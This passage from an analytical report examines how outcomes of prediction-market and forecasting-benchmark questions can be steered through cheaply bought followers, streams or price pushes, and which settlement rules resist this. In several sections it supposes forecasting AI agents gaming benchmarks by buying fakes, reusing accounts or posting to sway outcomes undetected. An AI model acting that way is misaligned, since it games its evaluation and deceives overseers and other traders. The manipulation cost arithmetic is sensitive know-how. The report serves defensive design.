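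Prizes give forecasters a financial reason to steer outcomes. In the spring 2026 bot tournament, Metaculus ranked entrants by total peer score, which on a yes-or-no question is 100 times the difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and the average of the others' scores. If the other bots forecast 60% and one bot raises the true probability to 95% and forecasts that, it can expect about 33 points. The runner-up finished 149 points behind the winner and could have expected to close that gap by steering five such questions out of 297.

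In an earlier Metaculus prize table, prizes grow with the square of the score. The leader had 4,020 points and won $9,658, while a forecaster with 499 points won $149. An extra 33 points would have been worth up to $160 to the leader but only about $20 to the other forecaster. The leader's gain would barely cover the $105 to $150 needed to move account X. A 1% chance of disqualification would cost the leader another $97 in expectation, so steering would lose money.

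On these figures, prize money alone is a weak reason to buy followers. First place may be worth much more to a company that wants customers or investors, but nobody has estimated how much. An entrant willing to cheat may also have cheaper options. Sempere and Lawsen point out that on platforms that score people relative to one another, a forecaster can look better by submitting bad forecasts from extra accounts.

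### What makes steering more profitable

Pushing a metric past its threshold costs less when it is already close. But distant thresholds can also be attractive because their Yes contracts are cheaper. A bettor with $600 can buy 1,000 contracts at 60 cents or 20,000 at 3 cents. The "Earrings" bet combined long odds with a song already near the top.

One purchase of fake engagement can also decide several bets. Music Business Worldwide counted dozens of Kalshi contracts on Spotify and Billboard charts. Robinhood's contract *Top artist on Spotify this year?* links to others on artists' weekly and full-year 2026 streams. If two of these contracts cover the same artist, each fake play counts toward both. For account X, a trader with 1,000 contracts on each of three exchanges would gain $1,050 from followers that still cost $105 to $150. Each exchange would see only a third of the trader's position,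 which would make the motive harder to spot.

Fake accounts can be reused. At 11 cents per phone verification, registering 6,000 TikTok accounts costs $660, far more than buying 6,000 followers from a reseller. After five to seven uses, however, owning the accounts becomes cheaper than buying followers each time, provided TikTok doesn't delete them first and running them costs little. An agent that enters hundreds of questions has more chances to reuse accounts than a person who bets on one.

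Some agents may not need to buy followers. An agent that can write and publish posts could attract real followers to account X, paying only for the computation. The cost depends on how many followers each post attracts. If each post costs one cent and it takes 20 posts to attract one follower, a thousand followers cost $200, about ten times as much as fake ones. If each post attracts two followers, a thousand cost $5.

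Followers gained this way are real people, so a purge of fake accounts would leave most of them in place. Posting also requires only access to an account, so agents that can't spend money can do it. An agent that posts about the subjects of its forecasts might be doing its ordinary job, so it would be hard to prove that it was trying to change the outcome.

Small markets attract less scrutiny, but they also limit the winnings, because a trader can win only what other people have staked. The most tempting target is a metric that takes little money to move and decides large bets. The Arena contract described earlier had about $5 million in volume, and a fraction of a point could have decided its outcome.

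When a benchmark takes its questions from a market, an agent gets the same score for a question with $379 of trading as for one with $5 million, so low stakes in the market do not protect the benchmark from manipulation.

### What makes it less profitable

A rival can spend money to push the metric the other way. For the trader with 1,000 contracts on account X, buying followers stops being profitable once the trader's estimate of the chance that a rival will cancel the purchase's whole effect exceeds a threshold of 57% to 70%, depending on the price of followers. If their efforts cancel out, both sides lose what they spent.

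Rivals can counter manipulation more easily on some questions than on others. If the question is which of two artists will have more listeners, each side can buy listeners for its own artist. Someone who has bet against account X can't respond in this way, and reporting fake followers rarely gets them removed in time.

Limited liquidity reduces the profit for anyone who has not yet bought the contracts. Suppose other traders offer 200 Yes contracts at 60 cents, 300 at 65 cents and 500 at 75 cents. Buying all 1,000 costs $690. If the manipulator then raises the chance of Yes to 95%, the expected profit is $260 before the cost of followers and $110 to $155 after it. Someone who already held the contracts would expect to gain $200 to $245 after the same cost. Traders who learn that a metric is easy to fake may also stop offering long odds against an upset, which would make bets like the one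 on "Earrings" less profitable.

Exchanges look for winners who bet on unlikely outcomes, and a successful manipulator may look like one. Kalshi became suspicious of the MrBeast editor because of his "near-perfect trading success" on bets with low odds, according to GBH (2026). Kalshi also checks very small bets. In October 2026 it was reviewing three bets that stood to turn $173 into $9,600, according to Tupikova (2026). The bets backed Katie Zacharia at 1 and 2 cents before President Trump named her White House press secretary.

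The editor's case concerned inside information, and the bets on Zacharia raise the same suspicion, so neither shows how well Kalshi detects fake engagement. Still, a trader who bought plays for a song whose contract was priced at 3 cents would have a similar record of improbable wins. Repeated attempts also make discovery more likely. If each attempt has a 2% chance of detection, someone who tries 50 times has a 64% chance of getting caught.

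Benchmark organizers see forecasts but not trades. They could look for entrants who do unusually well on questions about followers, plays and votes, although an entrant who steered only a few outcomes would be hard to distinguish from a lucky one.

### How many questions rest on cheap metrics

No published estimate gives the share of forecasting questions that rest on cheaply bought metrics. Public question sets allow only loose limits.

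Half of the 500 questions in each ForecastBench round come from datasets, which the Forecasting Research Institute lists as ACLED (political violence), DBnomics and FRED (economic statistics), Yahoo Finance and Wikipedia. Buying followers or plays would not affect these figures, although anyone can edit most Wikipedia pages. The other half come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and no published breakdown shows how many of them resolve on online metrics. Fake engagement could therefore decide at most about half of all the questions, and probably far fewer, since these platforms also ask about elections, wars and company decisions.

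The questions in Metaculus's bot tournaments are no easier to classify. Metaculus sorts the spring questions by subject into 17 categories, including politics, law, space and "Sports & Entertainment," but these categories don't show what settles each question. A question about a musician could resolve on a chart that anyone can pay to influence or on an award that a jury decides.

Music bets on Kalshi appear to make up roughly 0.4% to 0.6% of the money bet on Kalshi and Polymarket together. The Fader reports that people bet $500 million on Kalshi's music markets in about three and a half months, or about $143 million a month, and $25 billion on the two platforms in June 2026, which gives the higher share. Music Business Worldwide's figure of more than $400 million in 2026 by late April, or about $100 million a month, gives the lower one.

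Neither percentage is a good estimate of the exposed share. Both compare one exchange's music bets with two exchanges' total for a different month, and both include bets on outcomes such as awards, which fake plays don't decide. They also leave out Polymarket's music bets and every contract on follower counts, review scores and Arena rankings. A better estimate would require recording the gap, the unit price and the amount at stake for each question in a sample.

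## When and how often the metric is read

If a question settles on a single reading, a manipulator only has to distort the metric at that moment. A platform can make this harder by averaging several readings, picking the reading time at random, or waiting for corrections before it pays. In August 2026, Polymarket started averaging the prices that settle its Bitcoin contracts, and the results are the best field evidence so far on any of these remedies.

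### Bitcoin bets that settled on one price

Polymarket's five-minute contract pays $1 if Bitcoin's price at the end of a round is at or above its price at the start. A new round begins every five minutes, day and night. Until August 2026, both prices were single readings from Chainlink, an oracle that combines prices from many exchanges, so a burst of Bitcoin trading in the last few seconds could decide a bet.

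In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu compare trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, before and after the contract launched on 12 February 2026. After the launch, order flow (the dollar imbalance between buying and selling) in the last ten seconds of a round rose by about 50% relative to earlier in the round.

The rise was about 3.9 times as large in rounds that were still close to even odds, where a small push could change the result. In those rounds, about a quarter of the final price movement reversed within ten seconds.

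To find individual pushes, Dai and colleagues divided the order flow in each round's last ten seconds by the typical ten-second order flow earlier in the same round. They labeled the tenth of rounds with the highest ratios, all at least 16, as manipulated. This measure uses neither the contract's price nor the outcome. In these rounds, near-certain bets lost 34% of the time when a push went against them, compared with 1% in normal rounds. Someone who bought the unlikely side of those bets at 5 cents would have made about 29 cents per contract on average, before the cost of moving Bitcoin's price.

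To find who profited, the researchers counted a wallet (an account on the blockchain) as a manipulator if it traded in at least five manipulated rounds and made at least $2,000 in them overall. Only 821 of about 243,000 wallets qualified. Over eight weeks, they made $8.2 million in the manipulated rounds, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million.

These labels are based on profits, not on evidence of intent. Any group of wallets chosen for its profits will look successful, and some of the 821 may just have been lucky. Lucky traders would also have roughly broken even in normal rounds, as this group did. The 34% figure doesn't prove intent either, because a large sale of Bitcoin for an unrelated reason could also overturn a bet.

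One innocent explanation for the pushes is hedging, in which a trader who has sold contracts buys Bitcoin to offset the risk. Dai and colleagues argue that hedging can't explain the overturned bets. When a contract is almost certain to pay, its value barely changes with Bitcoin's price, so its seller has little to hedge. The pushes are also suspicious because they began when the contract launched and were largest where they could decide the outcome.

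### What happened after Polymarket started averaging

Polymarket switched the five-minute contract to a 30-second average on 7 August 2026 and to a 60-second average on 14 August. If a trader raises the price by A for a fraction f of the averaging period, the average rises by f × A. Raising Bitcoin's price by $30 for the last ten seconds therefore raises a 60-second average by only $5.

Dai and colleagues compared the 79 days before the switch with 79 days under the 60-second rule. In the earlier period, 921 wallets met their definition of a manipulator and made $7.4 million in manipulated rounds. In the later period, the same wallets made $8,000 in such rounds, although 323 of them were still trading.

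Part of that drop would probably have happened anyway, because the researchers chose the wallets for their earlier profits, and any luck behind those profits was unlikely to repeat. Figures for the whole market avoid this problem. Compared with the months before any of these contracts existed, order flow in the last ten seconds was 30% higher just before the switch and 13% higher after it. After the switch, the extra order flow in close rounds disappeared, and pushes against a side with at least a 90% chance of winning succeeded 2.5% of the time, about the same as the 2.0% rate at which such sides lost in normal rounds.

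Manipulators could have adapted by spreading their trades over the full minute, but the researchers found little evidence of this. The exchange operator CME also settles its hourly event contracts on an average of prices from the final 30 seconds or minute.

Polymarket's fifteen-minute Bitcoin contracts attracted much less manipulation even before the switch. They raised order flow in the last ten seconds by about 7% but had no detectable effect on Bitcoin's price. In the paper's model, more trading before the close tends to move the price further from its starting point, so a late push changes the outcome less often.

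This may be only part of the explanation. If Bitcoin's price follows a random walk, it typically moves about 1.7 times as far in fifteen minutes as in five, which makes near-ties about 42% rarer, but the rise in order flow was 86% smaller. The fifteen-minute figures also come from the months before the five-minute contract launched, when fewer traders may have thought of pushing the price.

A longer wait before the count is read gives less protection to questions about follower counts. Someone betting on an account's follower count can watch it for months, then buy followers on the last evening only if the count is close to the threshold. Exchanges also list several thresholds for the same account, so the count may well be close to one of them.

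### Averaging followers and streams

A trader who pushes up Bitcoin's price has to keep buying to hold it there, but fake followers stay until the platform deletes them. Suppose the question about account X used the average of its noon counts from 25 to 31 December. Buying 6,000 followers just before the last reading would raise the average by only 857, and raising it by 6,000 at that point would take 42,000 followers. Buying 6,000 before the first reading would raise the average by the full 6,000 if none disappeared.

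Deletions of fake followers make little difference over a week. In the 2025 purchase test, 43% of fake engagement on X was left after four weeks. If account X were on that platform and lost its fake followers at a steady rate matching that figure, an average of 92% of them would remain over the seven readings. Buying about 6,600 followers would then have the same effect on the average as buying 6,000 that were never deleted.

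The larger cost is that an early buyer knows less about the gap. Suppose account X's growth varies independently from day to day, with a standard deviation of 2,000 followers. Unexpected growth on the first day affects all seven readings, while growth on the last day affects only one, so the standard deviation of the average is

2,000 × √((7² + 6² + 5² + 4² + 3² + 2² + 1²)/7²) ≈ 3,380.

If the market settles on a snapshot taken the next day, raising the chance of Yes from 60% to 95% takes about 2,800 extra followers. If it settles on the weekly average, it takes 4,700, or 5,100 after allowing for deletions. At Surfshark's retail prices, the cost rises from between $39 and $56 to between $72 and $103. A trader with 1,000 contracts would still expect to gain $350 before paying for the followers, so a weekly average would not deter the trader from buying them.

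Averaging works better for streams, because plays from one day don't carry over to the next. Raising a song's average by 10,000 plays a day for a week takes 70,000 fake plays, no matter when the buyer orders them. If "Earrings" had needed the same boost of 523,000 plays on each of seven days, the cost at French prices would have been about €27,000 to €55,000, instead of €3,900 to €7,800. Spotify would also have had time to notice the fake plays before the week ended.

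The actual contract did the opposite of averaging: one day at number one was enough, so a manipulator could choose the easiest of 30.

### Averages, medians and weights

A platform could also use the median of several readings, which a single extreme day barely affects. If a song gets the same number of plays every day, raising its weekly median of daily plays by 10,000 takes 10,000 extra plays on each of four days, or 40,000 in all. That is fewer than the 70,000 needed to raise the average by the same amount, but a manipulator can't add them all on one day.

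*From Means to Medians* (2025) examines this choice for financial benchmarks, which are published reference prices used to settle other contracts. If tampering with each price has a fixed cost, the best benchmark drops some of the highest and lowest prices before averaging, and drops more as the fixed cost rises. If the cost depends only on how far the manipulator moves each price, and rises faster the further the price moves, a weighted average is better.

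Fake plays are sold by the thousand, and buying them on an extra day probably adds little fixed cost, so an average of daily readings seems better than a median for streams. A median may suit the war map that someone edited without permission, because an attacker would have to regain access, or keep the edit in place, over several days.

The benchmark literature also covers how much weight each observation should get. In *Robust benchmark design* (2021), Duffie and Dworczak model an administrator who estimates an asset's fair value from the prices of many transactions. Some traders hold other contracts that pay more if the estimate is too high or too low, and they can distort it by trading at a price that loses them money. The administrator can choose how much each transaction counts, but can't fine anyone.

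Duffie and Dworczak summarize their early results in the World Economic Forum's *How to make financial benchmarks more robust* (2014). The most accurate benchmark gives almost no weight to tiny transactions, because they are cheap to distort. The weight rises with transaction size and then levels off, so that a trader with a very strong motive to manipulate the benchmark can't dominate it with one huge trade.

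They also find that an administrator usually can't eliminate manipulation, and shouldn't even when it can, because the weights that would remove every incentive to manipulate make poor use of the honest data and leave the benchmark less accurate overall. A forecasting platform faces a similar choice. A one-year average of follower counts would be hard to distort for a single bet, but it would be little help in determining whether account X had a million followers on 31 December.

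Traders can get around a rule based on transaction size by splitting or combining trades. The 2014 version of *Robust benchmark design* shows that if the administrator can't detect or deter splitting, the best unbiased weighted average weights each price by the volume traded. Ten small trades then count as much as one large trade of the same total size. Follower counts lack this protection, because each extra account adds one to the total even if one person controls thousands of them.

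Economists disagree about volume weighting. Jarrow and Li (2022) find that it can encourage manipulation by a large trader, while equal weighting discourages such manipulation. They assume competitive markets in which the large trader can hide its orders among everyone else's.

Weighting each day equally would make a sudden burst of fake reviews less effective. Suppose a question used only the reviews from a 30-day month, and the product got five a day averaging 4.2 stars. Sixty-seven fake five-star reviews on one day would raise the average of all the reviews to 4.45. If the platform averaged each day's ratings first and then averaged the 30 days, the same burst would raise the result only to 4.22. A buyer of fake reviews could still reach about 4.45 by spreading the 67 evenly over the month, but would have to start on the first day.

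The hour of a reading also affects how easy the metric is to manipulate. In the five-minute Bitcoin contracts, 56% of manipulated rounds fell in the overnight hours, compared with 40% of normal rounds. Dai and colleagues note that the same amount of money moves the price further when few people are trading. A trending list read at four in the morning would probably be easier to manipulate for the same reason.

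### Random reading times

*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* mentions random closing times as another remedy but does not test them. With a random closing time, a manipulator's chance of affecting the reading equals the fraction of the possible closing period during which they can distort the metric. For example, a ten-second push on Bitcoin's price has a one-in-six chance of covering a random moment in the final minute.

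Random timing protects against short, large pushes better than averaging does. With a 60-second average, a trader who pushes the price for only ten seconds can make up for the short time by pushing it six times as far. With a single reading at a random moment, pushing further doesn't raise the chance that the reading falls within those ten seconds, so the trader has to hold the price for longer.

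Reading the metric at a random time makes short-lived fakes much less useful. The attacks on Twitter's trending list that Elmas and colleagues studied kept a phrase on the list for a median of 105 minutes. If the platform read the list at a random time of day, one such attack would have about a 7% chance of covering the reading. An attack that would add 35 percentage points to the chance of Yes if the reading time were known would add only about 2.6 points if it were random. A trader with 1,000 contracts would expect to gain $26 instead of $350. Covering the whole day would take about 14 attacks in a row.

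Reading a follower count at a random time does little to prevent manipulation, because someone who buys followers before the period starts will usually still have most of them whenever the count is read.

A secret reading time can leak, and whoever knows it can sell it or use it to bet. A platform can avoid needing a secret by recording the metric every hour and choosing one recording by public lottery after the period ends, so that nobody can know in advance which hour will count.

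Choosing the reading time at random also means that honest forecasters have to predict the metric over the whole period, and it adds luck to their scores. If account X gains 10,000 followers a day, its counts at the first and last noon of a week differ by about 60,000, so the choice of day could affect the result far more than 6,000 fake followers would. Picking a random minute within one hour would add less luck and would still help against manipulation that lasts only a few minutes.

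### Waiting for platforms to remove fakes

A platform that waits before settling a question gives the source time to correct its figures. A two-day wait would have been enough for "Earrings," but other fakes last much longer.

| Metric | Known removal times | Effect of a one-week wait |
|---|---|---|
| Plays of "Earrings" | Two days after the disputed Monday | Long enough for the removal |
| Fake engagement on X, 2025 | 57% gone after four weeks | Unknown, but probably well under 57% gone |
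| Fake engagement on Instagram, 2025 | 16% gone after four weeks | Probably less than 16% gone |
| Reviews of Amazon products whose sellers bought some | 43% eventually deleted, half of those after more than 53 days | Most still there |

Waiting also works only if the source publishes a corrected figure for the original date. A chart or a weekly total describes a fixed period, so the publisher can recalculate it. A profile page usually shows only the current count. If the question about account X used the count from 28 January instead of 31 December, a buyer would order the followers on 27 January.

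The platform could require a count of at least a million on both dates. For an account that had stopped growing, the buyer would then need fakes that lasted four weeks. At the 2025 rate on X, the buyer would need about 14,000 followers instead of 6,000, costing roughly $200 to $280. But an account gaining thousands of followers a day would pass a million by late January even if it lost every fake, so the second reading would not show whether the first had been manipulated.

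### How Kalshi's chart contracts treat corrections

Under Kalshi's *STREAMRANK* terms, only corrections made before a contract expires count. A contract expires at 10:00 AM Eastern time, at most a week after the date of the chart, and settles by the next day unless Kalshi is reviewing the outcome.

However, the terms move expiration earlier if the event that triggers a Yes occurs. The period for corrections can therefore end almost as soon as a song appears to reach number one, whereas it can last the full week if the song appears to miss. This helps someone who fakes plays to bring about a Yes, because there is less time for a correction to undo the result.

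A contract on the chart dated 29 June 2026 could have expired as late as 6 July, five days after Spotify removed the fake plays of "Earrings." An exchange could instead wait the full week every time and pay on the corrected chart, whichever side seemed to have won.

That rule would have changed the result only if Spotify had revised its chart, and Gil's report and Davies's account differ on whether it did. To cover both possibilities, the contract could specify that corrected play counts decide the ranking if the publisher doesn't reissue the chart.

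The source also has to catch fakes reliably. Suppose one person held all 70,000 "Earrings" contracts, the upper bound on the position, and the fake plays were sure to win the bet unless Spotify corrected them in time. To make the scheme unprofitable, Spotify would have to correct at least 96% of such attempts in time if the plays cost $2,600, or 87% if they cost $9,000. A lower rate would protect a contract with less money at stake.

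### Slower payment and false reports

Waiting ties up traders' money. At an interest rate of 5% a year, a week's delay costs about 0.1% of the amount held. That hardly matters to someone hoping to turn 3 cents into a dollar, but Davies describes risking about $200,000 to earn about $2,000. A week's delay would cost him $192, almost a tenth of his profit, and four weeks would cost him $767. Traders like him might demand better prices or stop betting against unlikely winners. Delay matters less in forecasting tournaments that award only points, although leaderboards would take longer to update.

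Averaging can also shift risk from one group of traders to another. The Full FX's *FX Fixes* describes a study of currency benchmarks in which a longer averaging period lowered clients' costs but increased risk for the dealers who traded with them. Firms that quote prices for event contracts may likewise find an averaged outcome harder to hedge.

If any complaint can delay payment, a trader who is about to lose has a reason to report fraud that didn't happen. The report is free, and it might lead the platform to remove genuine plays or the exchange to cancel the result. If every contract has a fixed wait before payment, complaints can't cause a delay, but they could still get genuine plays removed. An exchange could also require a deposit with each complaint and keep it if the source finds nothing wrong, though this might discourage honest reports from people with little money.

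A trader who had bet against a song could also buy obviously fake plays for it and then report them. If the exchange disqualified any song with fake plays, this would be a cheap way to win. If it subtracted only the fake plays, the trader would gain nothing, provided that Spotify could tell them from genuine ones.

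## Which metric is used and who decides the outcome

Averaging and waiting do little to protect a follower count from manipulation. A question writer can instead choose a metric that is harder to manipulate, or let whoever settles the question reject a suspicious figure.

### Five kinds of metric

| Metric | Cost of steering | Delay | Fit with the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw count, such as followers | Low: $14 to $20 per thousand at retail on most platforms | None | Exact for a question about the count, poor for one about popularity |
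| Count filtered for fraud, such as corrected song plays | The price of fakes that get past the filter | Two days for "Earrings," weeks or longer elsewhere | Closer to real interest, but depends on a secret filter |
| Count tied to payment or identity, such as verified-purchase reviews | About the price of the purchase or the identity check | Usually none | Leaves out people who don't pay or verify |
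| Audited statistic, such as a company's yearly sales | High for outsiders, possibly low for an employee who can alter records | Weeks to months | Good where one exists, but few cover a single account or song |
| Survey of a random sample | High: many real people must change their answers, or someone must corrupt the pollster | Days to weeks | Measures what people do or think, with sampling error |

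A fraud filter raises the price of each fake follower that survives. At $20 per thousand, 6,000 fake followers cost $120 without a filter. The same number of survivors would cost $600 if the filter removed 80% of fakes before the reading, and $12,000 if it removed 99%. Platforms rarely publish their catch rates, so a question writer can't tell which figure is closer to the real cost. A filter also doesn't remove followers gained through advertising.

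Requiring payment sets a minimum price for a fake, whether or not anyone catches it. A fake review of a $25 Amazon product cost an outsider about $27, more than a thousand times the retail price of a follower. The cost added by identity checks varies much more. Asking only for a phone number adds about ten cents per account, while asking for a passport probably adds far more.

An audit helps only against errors that the auditor looks for. The auditor may confirm that a company recorded its sales correctly without checking whether a bettor made some of the purchases. In a random survey, by contrast, the pollster chooses who answers, so a manipulator can't add respondents as they could in an online poll that anyone can join.

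### Two sturdier versions of the follower question

If account X also sells subscriptions, the writer could replace the follower question with this one:

> Will account X have at least 20,000 paying subscribers on 31 December, according to the figure the platform publishes after removing refunded and fraudulent payments?

If subscriptions cost $5 a month and the account is 600 subscribers short, filling the gap would cost at least $3,000, compared with $8 to $12 for 600 fake followers. The account's owner could do it for much less, because most of the subscription money would come back to the owner. An Amazon seller who buys reviews has the same advantage.

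This version measures how many people will pay, which may be only weakly related to how many follow the account. An account could double its audience without gaining any subscribers. This version also works only if the platform publishes a subscriber count, and many platforms don't.

A second version drops the platform's figures altogether:

> In a survey of 2,000 randomly chosen adults in the first half of January, will at least 4% say they follow account X?

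Raising the true share by 0.4 percentage points in a country of 250 million adults means winning a million real followers, and 6,000 fake ones would make no difference. But luck now matters more, because if the true share is 4.4%, the survey has nearly a one-in-five chance of finding less than 4%. Some people will also misremember whom they follow, and the account may have many followers abroad, whom the survey would miss. A survey costs too much for a market with $379 of trading, and it would be useless for an account that only a few thousand people follow.

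Both versions change the original question somewhat. This is an improvement if the sponsor wants to know whether account X is popular. But if a contract pays account X a bonus for reaching a million followers, forecasters have to predict the follower count itself, and the question writer can only make the count harder to fake or limit how much people can bet on it.

### Taking the median of several sources

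A question can also combine several sources, so that faking one of them isn't enough. Suppose it asks whether a song's weekly plays will rise by at least 10%, using the median of three streaming services. The true figures are 6%, 7% and 8%, so the median is 7% and the answer is No. Someone then buys enough plays on the first service to raise its figure to 40%. The median of the three is now 8%, so the answer is still No. If the question had used the average, it would have risen to about 18% and the answer would have been Yes.

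However, the median did move from 7% to 8%, because one faked source can push it as far as the higher of the two honest figures. If the third service had honestly shown 11%, the same purchase would have raised the median from 7% to 11% and changed the answer. So the protection is strongest when the honest sources agree with each other. A manipulator who has to fake two sources will also choose the two that are cheapest to fake.

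None of this works if the sources copy the same data. The market on the Kick account listed both the profile page and Social Blade, but Social Blade tracks the platform's count. If the page shows 6,000 bought followers, so will every site that takes its count from it. Kworb recorded the fake plays of "Earrings" because it takes its figures from Spotify.

Sources that collect data separately can still be linked. Chainlink combined Bitcoin prices from many exchanges, but traders could push the result in the last seconds of a round. When the price rises on one large exchange, traders elsewhere quickly follow it, so the other exchanges don't provide independent evidence.

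### What went wrong with LIBOR

The London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) was an interest rate used to set payments on loans and financial contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. Banks manipulated it even though it combined many sources and discarded the extremes.

To set LIBOR, each bank on a panel stated every working day the rate at which it thought it could borrow from other banks. With 16 banks on the panel, the administrator dropped the four highest and four lowest answers and averaged the other eight. A bank whose honest answer would have been among the four lowest could still raise the average by giving a very high answer. That answer would be dropped, but the fourth-highest of the other banks' answers would now be included in the average, and the lowest of the original middle eight would be dropped. If those two answers differed by 0.04 percentage points, LIBOR rose by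 0.005 points. On $100 billion of three-month contracts, that increase is worth about $1.25 million.

Traders at several banks held contracts that depended on LIBOR and asked colleagues to submit answers that favored those contracts. Some also coordinated with other banks, which defeats any method that assumes most sources are honest. During the 2008 financial crisis, banks also had reason to answer falsely because admitting they could borrow only at high rates would have made them look weak. The answers were estimates, so a false one was hard to disprove. The British Bankers' Association, the trade group that ran LIBOR, represented many of the banks whose answers it collected.

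The scandal became public in 2012, when Barclays admitted misconduct and paid about $450 million to British and American authorities. Britain then made LIBOR a regulated activity, moved it to an independent administrator and cut the number of published rates from 150 to 35, dropping those supported by too few real loans. Banks had to base their answers on actual transactions where they could.

Regulators phased out LIBOR despite those changes, because banks had largely stopped making the kind of loans it was meant to measure, and even honest answers remained partly guesswork. The main dollar rates based on bank submissions ended in June 2023. Their replacement, the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, is a median of rates on actual overnight loans, weighted by the size of each loan. More than $1 trillion of these loans take place each day, so moving the median takes an enormous amount of money.

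### What forecasters can take from the IOSCO principles

In 2013 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), an association of market regulators, published 19 principles for financial benchmarks. Under these principles, a benchmark's administrator should manage conflicts of interest, rely on real transactions where possible, publish its methods, keep records that an auditor can check, handle complaints, and plan for the benchmark changing or ending.

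The most useful idea for forecasting questions is that a benchmark's designer should compare the size of the market being measured with the volume of trading that depends on it. "Earrings" fails this test badly because traders held about $70,000 in contracts on a chart position that someone could buy for an estimated $2,600 to $9,000. An exchange that made this comparison before listing the contract could have chosen a monthly total or limited the size of each trader's position.

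Planning for change also applies to platform metrics, because platforms often alter how they count. Arena added votes from ordinary chats in May 2026, which changed the mix of votes behind any contract open at the time. A well-written question specifies how it will be settled if the publisher changes its method, rounds its counts or stops publishing them.

Most of the other principles depend on an administrator who accepts responsibility for the benchmark, but Spotify has made clear that it is not the exchanges' partner. An exchange can keep its own hourly records of a chart and publish its own rules, but it can't audit Spotify's fraud filter. Reforming LIBOR took a decade, and hundreds of trillions of dollars in contracts tied to the rate justified the effort. A small market on a follower count will never get that kind of attention, so switching to another metric is usually more realistic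 than reforming the existing one.

### How platforms decide what happened

Someone still has to declare what the chosen source shows. At Kalshi, employees check the source named in the rules, and a committee reviews ambiguous outcomes. This process is quick and makes one company accountable, but traders have to trust that company, which also earns money from the market.

UMA, the service Polymarket has used, lets outsiders propose a market's outcome. A proposer typically puts up a $750 bond, and anyone who disagrees can challenge the proposal by putting up the same amount. If nobody challenges it within a set period of two hours to two days, the proposal stands. Only about 1.5% of proposals are challenged. Holders of UMA's token vote on those, usually within four days.

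Liu and colleagues examined 3,323 of these disputes from before June 2026. In 54% of them, voters decided that someone had proposed an answer too early, so most disputes were about timing and give no sign of attempted cheating. In 24 of the 3,029 markets with usable data, however, the money at stake exceeded the value of the tokens needed to control the vote. That sum overstates what an attacker could make, since nobody is likely to hold every contract on the losing side. But UMA has no independent way to punish a dishonest majority, so the attacker might not lose the tokens.

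Liu and colleagues propose accepting a vote only when voters have risked enough of their own money. Under UMA's rules, an attacker needs 65% of the vote. If $1 million is at stake, voters must commit at least $1 million/0.65, or about $1.54 million, so that anyone who controls the result risks at least $1 million. After the vote, anyone can appeal to a trusted reviewer. If the reviewer finds that the voters were wrong, the result stands, but the voters forfeit their money, which can compensate the traders who lost.

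Voters also need a reason to check the evidence. The researchers simulated the rewards required if checking costs each voter an average of $0.20, $1 or $4. Rewards of about $20, $120 and $480, respectively, were sufficient for 99% of the markets with enough money behind the vote, so one forfeited $750 bond could pay for them. The checking costs are assumed, and nobody has run the system with real traders.

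### Panels of AI judges

An AI model can read a question's rules, search for evidence and return an answer for a few cents. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested whether several models do this better than one. Given the same search results, models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta answered 1,189 Kalshi questions that had already resolved. Always answering No would have been right 59% of the time.

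The best of the three models was right 82.4% of the time, and a vote among all three, weighted by each model's confidence, was right 83.4% of the time. If the models had made independent mistakes, a simple majority would have been right about 91% of the time. But when DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's was also wrong in 77% of cases. Shared mistakes weaken the panel in the same way that copying weakens a median of three websites.

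Debate made the models less accurate. After reading each other's arguments and revising their answers, they were right only about 76% of the time. Kota attributes this to confident but mistaken models persuading correct ones. Independent voting got 117 questions right that the debating panel got wrong, while the panel got 37 right that voting got wrong.

Accuracy also depended on the subject. The weighted vote was right on 93% of questions about sports and 88% about entertainment, but only 58% about companies. The panel also sometimes judged some outcomes of a market correctly and others wrongly from the same evidence.

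Kota suggests using AI judges only when all the models agree with high confidence and sending the other questions to people. On the 47% of questions that met this condition, the models were right 97.9% of the time. This approach would save a lot of work, but about 12 answers in 560 would still be wrong, which is a high error rate for contracts that pay real money. Much stronger models were available in 2026, and they might do considerably better.

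### An honest judge can still pay a manipulator

If bought followers push account X past a million, a Kalshi employee, UMA's voters and a panel of AI models will all resolve the market to Yes, because the rules count only the number shown on the page. Under Kota's proposal, the models would all give the same answer, so a faked number would probably be one of the easy cases that no person reviews.

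The tests of these systems don't measure this problem. Liu and colleagues assume that each question has a correct answer that voters can check from public evidence. Their system would punish a voter who rejected the page's count, even if that voter suspected fraud. Kota counts Kalshi's own decisions as the right answers, so an AI judge that rejected the fake plays of "Earrings" would have been marked wrong.

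A judge can help only if the rules allow more than reading the number. The rules could let the judge postpone payment while the source investigates, settle on a corrected figure, or void the question (cancel it and return people's money). To void a question about a song, the judge needs to know that fake plays changed the result, but not who bought them. If the song would have won without the fake plays, it should still win.

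Voiding can make steering unprofitable even if the judge misses many cases. A trader might pay 60 cents each for 1,000 Yes contracts on account X, then buy followers to raise the chance of Yes from 60% to 95%. If the exchange voids a win, the trader gets back the original $600 instead of receiving $1,000. If the followers cost $150, the scheme loses money on average once the exchange voids more than about 53% of such wins. If they cost $105, that threshold is about 64%.

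Refunds, however, give losing traders a reason to get a market canceled. Suppose a trader paid $400 for 1,000 No contracts that are now worth only about $50, because account X has a 95% chance of reaching a million followers. If the trader buys 1,000 obviously fake followers for $14 to $20 and the exchange cancels the market, the trader gets the $400 back. Canceling only when the fakes change the outcome would stop this, because the account would have passed a million anyway. An exchange could also pay holders the last fair price before the fakes appeared, as the Kick market does when the platform suspends the account. The No contracts would then pay about 5 cents each, so the trader would gain nothing from a cancellation.

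A forecasting tournament can drop a manipulated question from everyone's score. Dropping it also helps forecasters who were about to score badly on it, so the organizers should check whether one of them was responsible for the manipulation.

### Discretion and predictability

The more freedom a judge has, the more forecasters have to predict the judge's decision as well as the event. If a judge has a 5% chance of rejecting the published count for unpredictable reasons, someone who is certain what the count will be can't honestly forecast more than 95%. Traders will also suspect favoritism when a judge who works for the exchange overrules a public number.

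Judges already face disputes about what a question means. Liu and colleagues mention one Polymarket question about whether Ukraine's president wore a suit, and another about a Bitcoin sale that a company made before the deadline but disclosed afterwards. If judges also had to decide how much suspicion justifies canceling a result, they could face many more disputes.

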